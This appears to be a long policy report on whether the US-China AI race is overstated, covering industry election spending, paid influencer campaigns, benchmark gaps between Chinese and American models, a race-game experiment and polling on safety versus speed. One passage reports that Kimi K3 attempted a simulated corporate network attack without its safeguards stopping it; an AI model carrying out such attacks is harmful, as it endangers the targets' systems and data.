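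The amounts are also weak evidence of how strongly the donors believe in their cause. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in $79 million about every two hours. So much is at stake in federal policy that a supplier or investor who thinks the race claim is exaggerated, or that political spending is mostly wasted, could still find a donation of this size worth trying.

### How much of the money went on China

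Election filings list the amount spent, the candidate, and whether the spender supported or opposed the candidate, but not what the advertisements argued. Lobbying reports list bills and issues but omit what lobbyists said about them. Official records therefore don't show what share of the spending promoted the idea of a national AI race, and estimating it requires other evidence.

Leading the Future's main demand is closely tied to the race argument. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, July 2026) reported the industry's case that fifty different state regimes would slow development and give China an edge. But the campaign's best-known fights were about data centres, jobs and a state safety law. Although an AI supplier gave some of Public First's money, that money should not count towards the race argument, because the network was campaigning for more safeguards. Public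 First accounted for roughly two thirds of what the networks spent on Bores. Treating the whole $79 million as spending to promote a race with China would badly overstate the case.

The argument is much easier to find in advocacy outside elections. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, used it in the spring of 2026 to explain opposition to data centres. Its chief executive wrote that China could not build faster than America and was therefore trying to persuade Americans to handcuff themselves. He cited an article about Chinese state media coverage of American energy costs. In *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026), experts said it was far-fetched to think China was meaningfully driving the opposition. Samm Sacks of New America said state media tends to exploit arguments Americans are already having.

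This is a fairly clear case of threat inflation in the sense used here. The Chinese coverage was real, but the claim exaggerated it into a Chinese strategy for stopping American construction. The claim also gave suppliers a convenient way to blame Beijing instead of answering their critics. In a Gallup poll, 70% of Americans opposed having an AI data center built in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life.

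Capelouto also mentions a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. If the payment is hidden, viewers can't discount a favourite influencer's warning the way they can discount one from an AI company.

Other influencers seem to have been paid to promote the opposite policy. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026 by the watchdog group the Midas Project, identified more than 80 influencers and at least two dozen AI-related campaigns on the social network X. It found them through shortened links, which sent readers to a tracking address that recorded the influencer and the campaign before sending them on to the article. Many of the final addresses named Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for clicks or sign-ups.

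The most common themes were attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" and support for the Trump administration's line on chips, including Nvidia's sales to China. One promoted article, titled "Trump's latest move to ensure American AI dominance", was about the sale of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The race narrative can evidently be used to argue for selling chips to China as well as for withholding them.

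Model Republic has good evidence that Urban Legend ran these campaigns, but lacks good evidence of who paid for most of them. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz, but that doesn't show that they sponsored the rest. Urban Legend works for many clients, some with conflicting aims, and a campaign that helps Nvidia may have come from a client who wanted to help the administration.

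### People on both sides of the table

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had hired Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army who had left the Pentagon two months earlier, to advise on national security. Part of his job is to help OpenAI's staff understand what security institutions need, which is valuable knowledge for a company that wants to sell to them. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, quotes a professor at American University who sees possible conflicts of interest, and describes the appointment as part of OpenAI's wider move towards defence work.

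Such a career move can matter even if the official never does a future employer a favour, because officials who expect to work for suppliers one day may become reluctant to question what suppliers tell them. But a government that never hired from the industry, or never let its staff go there, would know less about AI and be easier to fool. Driscoll's appointment gave OpenAI access to his experience, but it isn't evidence that he exaggerated anything about China while in office.

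The overlap between suppliers and government advisers was closer on the National Security Commission on AI. Its fifteen members included Eric Schmidt, the chairman, and executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. All four companies sell cloud computing and stood to gain from the higher Pentagon spending that the commission recommended. The government had reason to appoint these executives, because few officials in 2018 knew as much about AI. But it could have used their knowledge with less risk of bias by taking evidence from them and leaving the recommendations to people with no financial interest in the outcome.

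Model Republic links Innovation Council Action, another group that does not disclose its donors, to David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser. Several of the influencer campaigns promoted articles by the group's senior policy adviser. It is hard to tell whether the industry is influencing Sacks or Sacks is using the industry's methods to defend his own policy.

Supporters of AI safety have built a similar network around Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close links to Anthropic. The network includes two research organisations the foundation funded, CSET and RAND. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, sat on Schmidt's commission, joined the Biden White House in 2021 and became head of RAND in 2022. The chip controls he and his colleagues favoured also suit Anthropic.

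A critic who thinks Schmidt's connections discredit his commission should be at least as wary of these connections. But the network was probably not set up to serve Anthropic, since the foundation began funding CSET in 2019 and Anthropic did not exist until 2021. A shared belief that advanced AI is dangerous is enough to explain why the same people funded research on chip controls and were later comfortable with a company that supports those controls, though it doesn't make their estimate of China more accurate.

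## How large the gap between American and Chinese AI is

In 2026 the best Chinese AI models were probably four to nine months behind the best American ones on broad tests. They were closer in some kinds of coding and further behind in hacking. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that every model to top the index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

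### DeepSeek V4: eight months or two

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's new V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months.

CAISI used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It treated the models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability *a*, each question has a difficulty *d*, and the chance of a correct answer is

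1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*)).

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the test results, then put the abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

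The choice of tests seems to explain the disagreement with DeepSeek. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but on a programming test that CAISI had never published, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. When every good model gets nearly full marks on a test, the scores can't show which is better, and developers can train on public questions. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which V4 did badly. But it has a stake in the result, since its parent agency, NIST, counts it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

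### Kimi K3 and the claim that the lead was gone

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared America's commanding lead "gone". K3 had beaten the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see).

K3 was still behind on broader tests, but the size of the gap depended on the index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) identified the American models that scored just above and just below K3 and counted the months since their release. K3 trailed by 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight to short coding problems and to tasks that models carry out on their own as agents, and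 K3 is strong at both. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each test from the results, much as CAISI does. But K3's score on Epoch's index was preliminary, and scaling01 had to calculate it from the few results available.

These figures measure how long ago American models first reached K3's level. Another measure is how long Chinese models will take to match the best American model, Claude Mythos Preview. scaling01 projects that they will do so in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The lag in the same week can therefore be put at five months or 11 months, depending on the measure. The projection is less certain because it assumes that Chinese progress stays on trend and uses an estimated score for Mythos.

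Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, put the gap at perhaps three to five months after K3, down from six to nine.

K3 did much worse at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, while K3 turned none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The results were preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score is based only on the 41 flaws.

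A lag measured on the day a Chinese model comes out is the smallest it will be until the next Chinese release. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 on Epoch's index by the autumn. K3's preliminary score was 155.5. Epoch AI calculated that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the 10.5-point gap equals about nine months. This estimate ignores any Chinese model released after K3, so the true lag may have been shorter. In late November, Ahmed (2026) also gave nine months as the upper limit of how far Chinese models might fall behind, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

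### Why months and percentages mislead

The size of the gap in months depends on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI found that, in early 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, eight points would take seven months, so American progress must have been faster than usual. If the leader speeds up, the follower can fall further behind in ability even as the lag in months shrinks.

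Percentage estimates of the gap are inconsistent. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7%. In June, Bloomberg Intelligence measured 6%, as reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, a report in the state newspaper China Daily, gave "around 3 percent" and called that the lowest on record. The 6% in June could not have been a record low if the same gap had already been 2.7%, so these figures can't all measure the same quantity.

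Even on a single scale, a percentage is a poor measure of the gap, because the zero point is usually arbitrary. On CAISI's scale, V4 is 37% below GPT-5.5. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 20% without any change in either model. On Epoch's index in December 2025, the best Chinese model scored about 145 and the best American model 154, a gap of less than 6%. Yet an American model had already passed 145 in April.

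*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging every generation of models by the same benchmarks, because old tests become too easy and new ones target whatever models currently find hard.

All these measurements also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. If American companies spend longer than Chinese ones on safety tests before release, as scaling01 believes, the lag between released models will look smaller than the real one. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models.

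### Compute, money and use

The American lead in compute is much larger than its lead in capability. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 120 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. Grok 4 scored only about two points higher, within the margin of error. Epoch marks its figure for Grok as speculative, and Kimi's developers could draw on four more months of published research. Still, the difference in compute alone would suggest a far wider gap in scores. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (2026) also credits Chinese laboratories with getting more out of less compute.

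A shortage of chips does hold China back. Kyle Chan said in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (June 2026) that export controls were slowing Chinese laboratories and making it harder for them to train very large models. China has the advantage in electricity because its grid has more spare capacity and it is adding more.

Stanford's figures show the United States ahead on some measures and China ahead on others. American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion, and the United States produced 50 leading models to China's 30. China led in robots and in publications, with 41% of the top papers. Private investment is a poor basis for comparison because the Chinese state pays for much of the work.

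The ranking in adoption may already be changing. David Edelman, a former Obama administration official, said on the podcast that some American companies were uneasy about Chinese open models but used them anyway because they cost 5% as much. His claim is hearsay about unnamed firms, and CAISI found a smaller saving. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Cloutier and colleagues think nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whereas K3 and its Chinese rival GLM 5.3 can do many of the tasks customers pay Anthropic for.

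### Public claims beside the measurements

Some public claims about the gap are specific enough to test against scores from the same period. The table includes four well-known remarks from 2024 and 2025. It also includes a comment by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Brookings played on its podcast, and the title of a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, which Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quoted. The lags up to 2025 come from Epoch's index.

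| Date | Speaker | Claim | Measured lag | Estimate of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | America is two or three years ahead | At most 14 months | Too low |
| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | China is no longer more than a year behind | About four months | Right |
| June 2025 | David Sacks, White House | China is three to six months behind | About five months | Right |
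| November 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | China is nanoseconds behind | About seven months | Too high |
| June 2026 | Scott Bessent, Treasury | China is "trailing substantially" | About eight months (CAISI) | Too vague |
| July 2026 | Ryan Fedasiuk | China has caught up | Four to five months (scaling01) | Too high, except in some coding |

OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the American lead was "not wide" and was narrowing. It was accurate to say the lead was not wide, and reasonable at the time to say it was narrowing, because the Chinese lag had been over a year in 2023. But the lead did not keep narrowing, and CAISI's trend lines still showed a lag of roughly eight months in spring 2026.

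President Trump's statement that America leads China "by a lot", which Brookings also played, is as hard to test as Bessent's. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's statement that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race" doesn't measure the gap.

DeepSeek's suggestion that V4 was two months behind American models was further off than most American estimates. Chinese companies also want to impress customers, so American commentators who repeat their figures can exaggerate China's strength without being influenced by American suppliers.

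On this evidence, suppliers have usually been about right on how close China is, and Huang's remark is the exception. The claim that a lead of a few months will decide which country dominates is harder to support, and no benchmark can test it.

### What China is trying to do

In August 2025 the State Council followed its 2017 plan for world leadership in AI with the AI+ Initiative, which is mostly about putting AI to use. It calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In October 2025 the Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) endorsed AI+ and called for extraordinary measures to make breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. The 2017 plan and AI+ set dates for leadership and adoption but not for superintelligence.

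Chan describes the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". They take AI very seriously, he says, but want it in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, much as they once wanted the internet there. Some founders talk about AGI, but he does not think it is their overriding goal.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* makes the strongest version of this case, that the race to superintelligence is largely an American story. Rendall and colleagues agree that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were in such a race, and note that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Moonshot's decision to publish K3 supports their view, because a government that expected the first superintelligence to rule the world would probably not let a leading laboratory give away its best model.

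Rendall and colleagues say their claim covers only China's public behaviour, and a secret programme would not appear in published plans. Companies may also want something different from the state. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive made AGI his company's primary objective. Edelman calls the race framing simplistic, but he thinks that the idea of a race is "more baked into the dynamic in China" and that American officials use it more to justify what they already want to do.

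### The case that the rivalry is real

China can be a serious rival without pursuing superintelligence. In April 2026 CAISI put the best Chinese model it had tested eight months behind, and by July K3 had cut the lag to perhaps five. Officials who had relied on the April figure were poorly prepared for K3. Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China has dozens of strong laboratories to America's three leading ones, so the next surprise could come from many places.

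Some of the progress may depend on copying. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of using millions of exchanges with American systems for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic competes with these companies, so the accusation serves its interests, but federal agencies have also accused six Chinese firms of training on American models. Analysts told Osmonbekov that copying was not the only reason for Chinese progress. Smugglers have also brought restricted Nvidia chips into China, according to Axios.

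Copying makes the lag hard to interpret. A laboratory that learns mainly from the answers of a rival's models can follow closely but will struggle to overtake, and it may fall back if the rival cuts off access. But a country can still use capabilities it has stolen or copied, so a lead of several months offers little protection if espionage is easy.

Military use is the hardest part to measure. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an open model from Meta to gather and process intelligence. Their work shows interest in military AI, but not how well the tool works. K3 gives a better idea of what a model behind the frontier can do. In one of ten attempts, it completed the simulated attack on a small company network with no active defenders, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. But anyone can now download K3, so its danger depends on what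 it can do, whether or not American models can do more.

A small lag could also become decisive. According to what *The three main doctrines* calls the dominance doctrine, AI will eventually do most AI research. The leader would then improve faster than its rivals, and a lead of months could grow until nobody could catch up. Someone who believes this has good reason to worry about a five-month gap in either direction. But this is a forecast that existing measurements support only weakly. Chinese models have stayed within 14 months of the frontier since 2023 despite having far less compute.

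Several developments in 2026 made the rivalry look more like the one American officials describe. Chinese models began to attract paying customers. Both governments put new limits on the chip trade. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, now reports the gap with American models much as American newspapers do. These developments weaken the claim that Americans are only imagining the contest, though they don't show that Beijing has adopted superintelligence as a goal.

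### Why nobody can count AI like launchers

Belief in the missile gap ended once satellites showed how few launchers the Soviet Union had. AI has no comparable unit to count, because a company can copy a model onto thousands of machines, and the same model can rank first in web design and far behind in hacking. Americans can also run K3, so it isn't exclusively Chinese in any useful sense.

Satellite photographs can still help analysts estimate compute. They show a data centre's size, cooling equipment and power lines, which indicate roughly how much electricity it uses. Edelman notes that American companies already describe their data centres by power instead of by number of chips. But photographs do not show whether the chips inside are new or old, whether they are Huawei chips or smuggled Nvidia ones, or whether they are training a frontier model or recommending videos. Chinese companies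 also rent data centres abroad, so photographs of China would miss part of their compute.

Photographs are most useful for ruling things out. A Chinese crash programme on the scale of the largest American projects would need enormous buildings and power supplies, which would be hard to hide. Finding no sign of them would be good evidence against such a programme, just as the absence of construction workers and factories in 1960 was good evidence against a Soviet force of 500 missiles. It would not rule out a smaller laboratory that had found a better method, and Chinese companies have made much of their progress by finding better methods.

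For models already on the market, testing is a better substitute for satellite reconnaissance because several groups can repeat it and get results within days of a release.

### How a false race could become a true one

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now. Suppose American leaders announce that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world, and restrict China's access to chips to make sure it comes second. Chinese leaders who had wanted AI mainly for their factories would have a reason to fear an American victory. If they responded with a crash programme, Americans would take it as proof that they had been right. This is Jervis's security dilemma, except that the original danger was largely imaginary.

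Part of this sequence has already happened. Chan says that export controls have given Chinese policymakers a stronger incentive to build a chip industry that does not depend on foreigners. American advocates of tighter controls can now cite that industry as a threat. But China was already trying to make its own chips under its Made in China 2025 plan, which dates from 2015, so the broad controls of October 2022 strengthened an existing policy. A country can also want its own chips for reasons other than building superintelligence.

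The United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened chip controls, including through the decision to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Chinese leaders who watched American policy as well as American speeches would have got a mixed message.

A real race to superintelligence would probably change how Chinese laboratories behave. They might stop publishing their best models, the state might concentrate scarce chips in one or two laboratories, and leading researchers might disappear from public view, as nuclear physicists did during the Second World War. Any one of these changes could have a cause unrelated to a race. For example, a company might stop giving its models away because it wants to charge for them. Several changes together would be much stronger evidence of a race than speeches about winning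 it.

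## Experiments and surveys on racing and safety

Formal models of AI races predict that developers will take more risks when a rival is close. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* by paying pairs of participants to run imaginary companies competing for "technological supremacy".

### The race game

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for online studies. Of these, 340 finished, and most of the others ran out of time. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

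In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice, earnings and progress. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice one and a half steps. Each round also paid a small sum, in units worth two pence:

| Player's choice | If the rival chose Safe | If the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

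From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 units, or £2, and players who tied split the prize.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked losing all earnings from the race, a risk losers did not face. The chance of this loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

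Players often chose Unsafe at every level of risk, 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers expected the 90% maximum to make players more careful than the 60% maximum, but the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations. The 10% group was less careful, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added that group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in carefulness was not significant in a regression that controlled for nationality and other traits.

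The rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe, depending on which other variables the regression included. At the top of that range, a player who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one.

Some of this may not be a response to the rival. If both players in a pair are reckless from the start, each one's Unsafe choices will tend to follow the other's. The researchers had planned a different model in advance, which allows for such differences between pairs. In that model, for players who had just chosen Safe themselves, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by only about 1.3, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

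The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, so trailing players were more likely to choose it. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, a larger lead was associated with slightly higher odds of choosing Unsafe again. In simpler regressions that average over these situations, players who were ahead were no more careful than those who were behind.

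Players' general attitude to risk did not significantly predict how often they chose Unsafe, whether or not the analysis accounted for the race's history and the players' positions. To measure that attitude, the experiment had each player pick one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round tended to choose it more often later, though this link became marginal once the analysis included what happened in between.

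The findings about rivals and position come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their original predictions failed. Someone should repeat the experiment with these findings as the predictions.

### From players to laboratories

The rules of the game explain part of the behaviour. A player who was sure to lose had no financial reason to choose Safe, because setbacks affected only winners and Unsafe always paid 1.4 units more. A player who was sure to win a nine-round race in the 60% group had a strong reason to choose Safe, because each Unsafe choice added seven or eight units in expected losses. The game had no outsiders who could be hurt, whereas a real laboratory that trails its rivals can still cause an accident that hurts people outside the company.

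Every pair was in a race, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. Players also saw the true score, whereas critics of AI suppliers worry about people falsely believing that a race is close. To test the effect of that belief, researchers would have to tell some players that their rival was further ahead than it really was.

The stakes and the decision makers in the game were also very different from those in a real AI race. Each player decided alone, within two minutes, for a prize of £2. A laboratory's decision to skip a test involves engineers, lawyers and executives, any of whom may object, and the company has a reputation to protect. But it may also have billions of dollars at stake, so it isn't clear whether a laboratory would be more or less careful than the players. A state differs even more from the players, because it can regulate its own companies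 and negotiate with the other side.

The finding most likely to apply to AI laboratories is that participants tended to answer a rival's Unsafe choice with their own. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people behave similarly in repeated games of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If laboratories respond the same way, a claim that Chinese developers are skipping safety tests could do more harm than a claim that they are catching up.

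### Testing the message

An older experiment tested the race narrative itself. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by a research group then at Oxford, describes how researchers told American respondents that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles:

- The first, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official, argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
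- The second, with a quotation from Elon Musk, warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The third gave the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

All respondents then judged two statements. One favoured more spending on military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other favoured working hard to cooperate with China, even if America had to give up some of its advantages.

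Only the Musk article clearly changed opinions, reducing agreement with the military spending statement by 27%. The article urging America to stay ahead had little effect, perhaps because everyone, including the comparison group, had already read that an arms race was under way. The Hawking article carried the same warning as the Musk one but did not have the same effect, so it is hard to say why the Musk article changed opinions. The experiment is also old. Americans have since heard the race argument for several more years, and many now use AI.

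The closest test on officials dates from late 2021. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe sending every US state legislator, about 7,300 people, one of six emails chosen at random. Some told a story, such as the growing competition with China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others offered neutral facts about AI, and a comparison group received only basic information about the think tank that sent the emails.

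Emails that told a story got 30% more engagement than the basic email, and emails with neutral facts did about as well. The researchers measured engagement by clicks on the material and by sign-ups and attendance for a webinar. Emails about economic and geopolitical competition engaged legislators in either party no more than emails about social and ethical harm. Stories about China and stories about wrongful arrests can therefore both get a legislator's attention. These measures do not show how the legislators would have voted, and state legislators may respond to China differently from members of Congress, who deal with foreign policy.

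An experiment in China comes closer to showing that talk of rivalry can make people accept less protection. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* describes how researchers reminded some Chinese internet users of the competition with America in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies. The result concerns privacy, and people may accept a risk to their own data more readily than a risk from an untested model. Still, the companies that would receive the data gain from users' sense of national rivalry, much as critics say American suppliers do.

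Newer American research on messages provides more evidence about who is receptive to a message than about how much it changes opinion. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), conservatives were more concerned than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get control of chips and use them against the United States.

### What the polls asked

Polls can make Americans look eager to race or eager to regulate, depending largely on whether the question mentions a trade-off. RAND researchers asked 2,000 people how important American leadership in AI was, and concluded in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) that the public shared the Trump administration's view of AI as a must-win contest. For *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults a similar question that June. Neither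 question mentioned anything people would have to give up.

Other pollsters did include a trade-off in their questions. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 Gallup survey that set safety rules against speed. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 about stricter rules and the lead over China. Politico reported in May 2026, in *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda*, that it had asked Trump voters to choose between safety and beating China. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a later Politico poll that asked about slowing down.

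| Poll | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important it is for America to lead in AI, from 0 to 10 | 37% said 10, and 72% said 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important it is for America to be the world's leader in developing AI | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keeping safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or developing it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
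| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if America might lose its lead to China | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, May 2026 | Safe and well-regulated AI even if China develops faster, or speed to beat China even with fewer safeguards | "MAGA" Trump voters 42% each way; 54% of other Trump voters for safety |
| Politico, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Divided |

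RAND's conclusion is stronger than its question supports. The 72% includes people who answered 6, only one point above the middle of a scale from 0 to 10. Pew's scale used words instead of numbers, and fewer than half of Americans chose one of its top two answers. RAND also found that people who knew more about AI thought American leadership more important but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. For some respondents, then, wanting America to lead may come more from enthusiasm for the technology than from fear of a rival.

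Poll wording can also favour caution. TIME reported on a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower development. In it, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Few people would choose to be careless, and the question tied the careful approach to keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists. Gallup's partner, by contrast, was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt set up after his AI commission closed. Because that group is so concerned with competition, it had little reason to want Gallup's finding that 80% of Americans would choose safety rules over speed, which makes the finding more credible.

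The September Politico poll and the Change Research poll asked about different trade-offs, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. A voter can support strict testing and still oppose a slowdown. In the later poll, 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. If people who accept that possibility are still divided over falling behind, the race argument has some influence on them.

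### Wanting to lead and wanting rules

In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if development slowed, so at least 59% must have given both answers. In March 2025, Change Research found that majorities supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's progress, but also wanted stricter rules at home, even if these made American companies less competitive.

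These answers are consistent, because someone can rate leadership 8 out of 10 and safety 9 out of 10. Only a question that forces a choice will show which matters more to them. People may also doubt that they have to choose, because a rule that prevents a disaster could help a country stay ahead. In the GovAI experiment, answers to the statements on military spending and on cooperation with China were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so many respondents evidently did not see the two policies as alternatives.

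The same pattern appears when people rank goals. Some 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September poll of 2,140 people. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

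In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a method that makes the trade-off less obvious to respondents. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary regulations and asked which they preferred. The regulations varied in whether they promoted innovation or safety, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose regulations that prioritized safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritized innovation. This effect was about four times as large as that of either of the other features.

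The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the effect was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). They preferred national to international regulation and Americans had no clear preference, whereas respondents in the other five countries favoured international rules. Rivalry between the two leading AI powers may explain this, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary what respondents heard about a race. "Innovation" is also a milder word than "falling behind China", so their result doesn't show that respondents would still prefer safety if warned about falling behind China.

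### Voters and policymakers

Many Americans believe that China leads in AI, while most suppliers claim only that it is close behind. In June 2026, 36% of Americans told Pew that China was more advanced in AI and only 12% that the United States was, although American models had topped Epoch AI's index since 2023. The public's error predates most of the current advertising, since the GovAI researchers had already found that slightly more Americans gave China's AI research a rating of at least "above average" than gave their own country's research that rating. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that people in key allied countries also increasingly see China as the leader. Lobbying in Washington is unlikely to be the main reason for their view.

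Believing that China is ahead does not necessarily make people want to race. Pew found that 43% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans thought China was more advanced, yet 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called American leadership extremely or very important. Women were more likely than men to think China was ahead and less likely to put a high value on leading. These comparisons cannot show how changing someone's belief would affect their other views, but they give little support to the idea that overestimating China is enough to turn voters against safety rules.

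The argument does seem to work better on Republicans. In the Gallup survey, which mentioned slower development but not China, 79% of Republicans wanted to keep the rules. In Politico's poll, which mentioned China, 54% of Trump voters outside the MAGA movement and 42% of those within it supported safety. The polls covered different groups in different years, so the mention of China probably doesn't explain the whole difference. To isolate its effect, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of a sample the same question and mention China to only one half.

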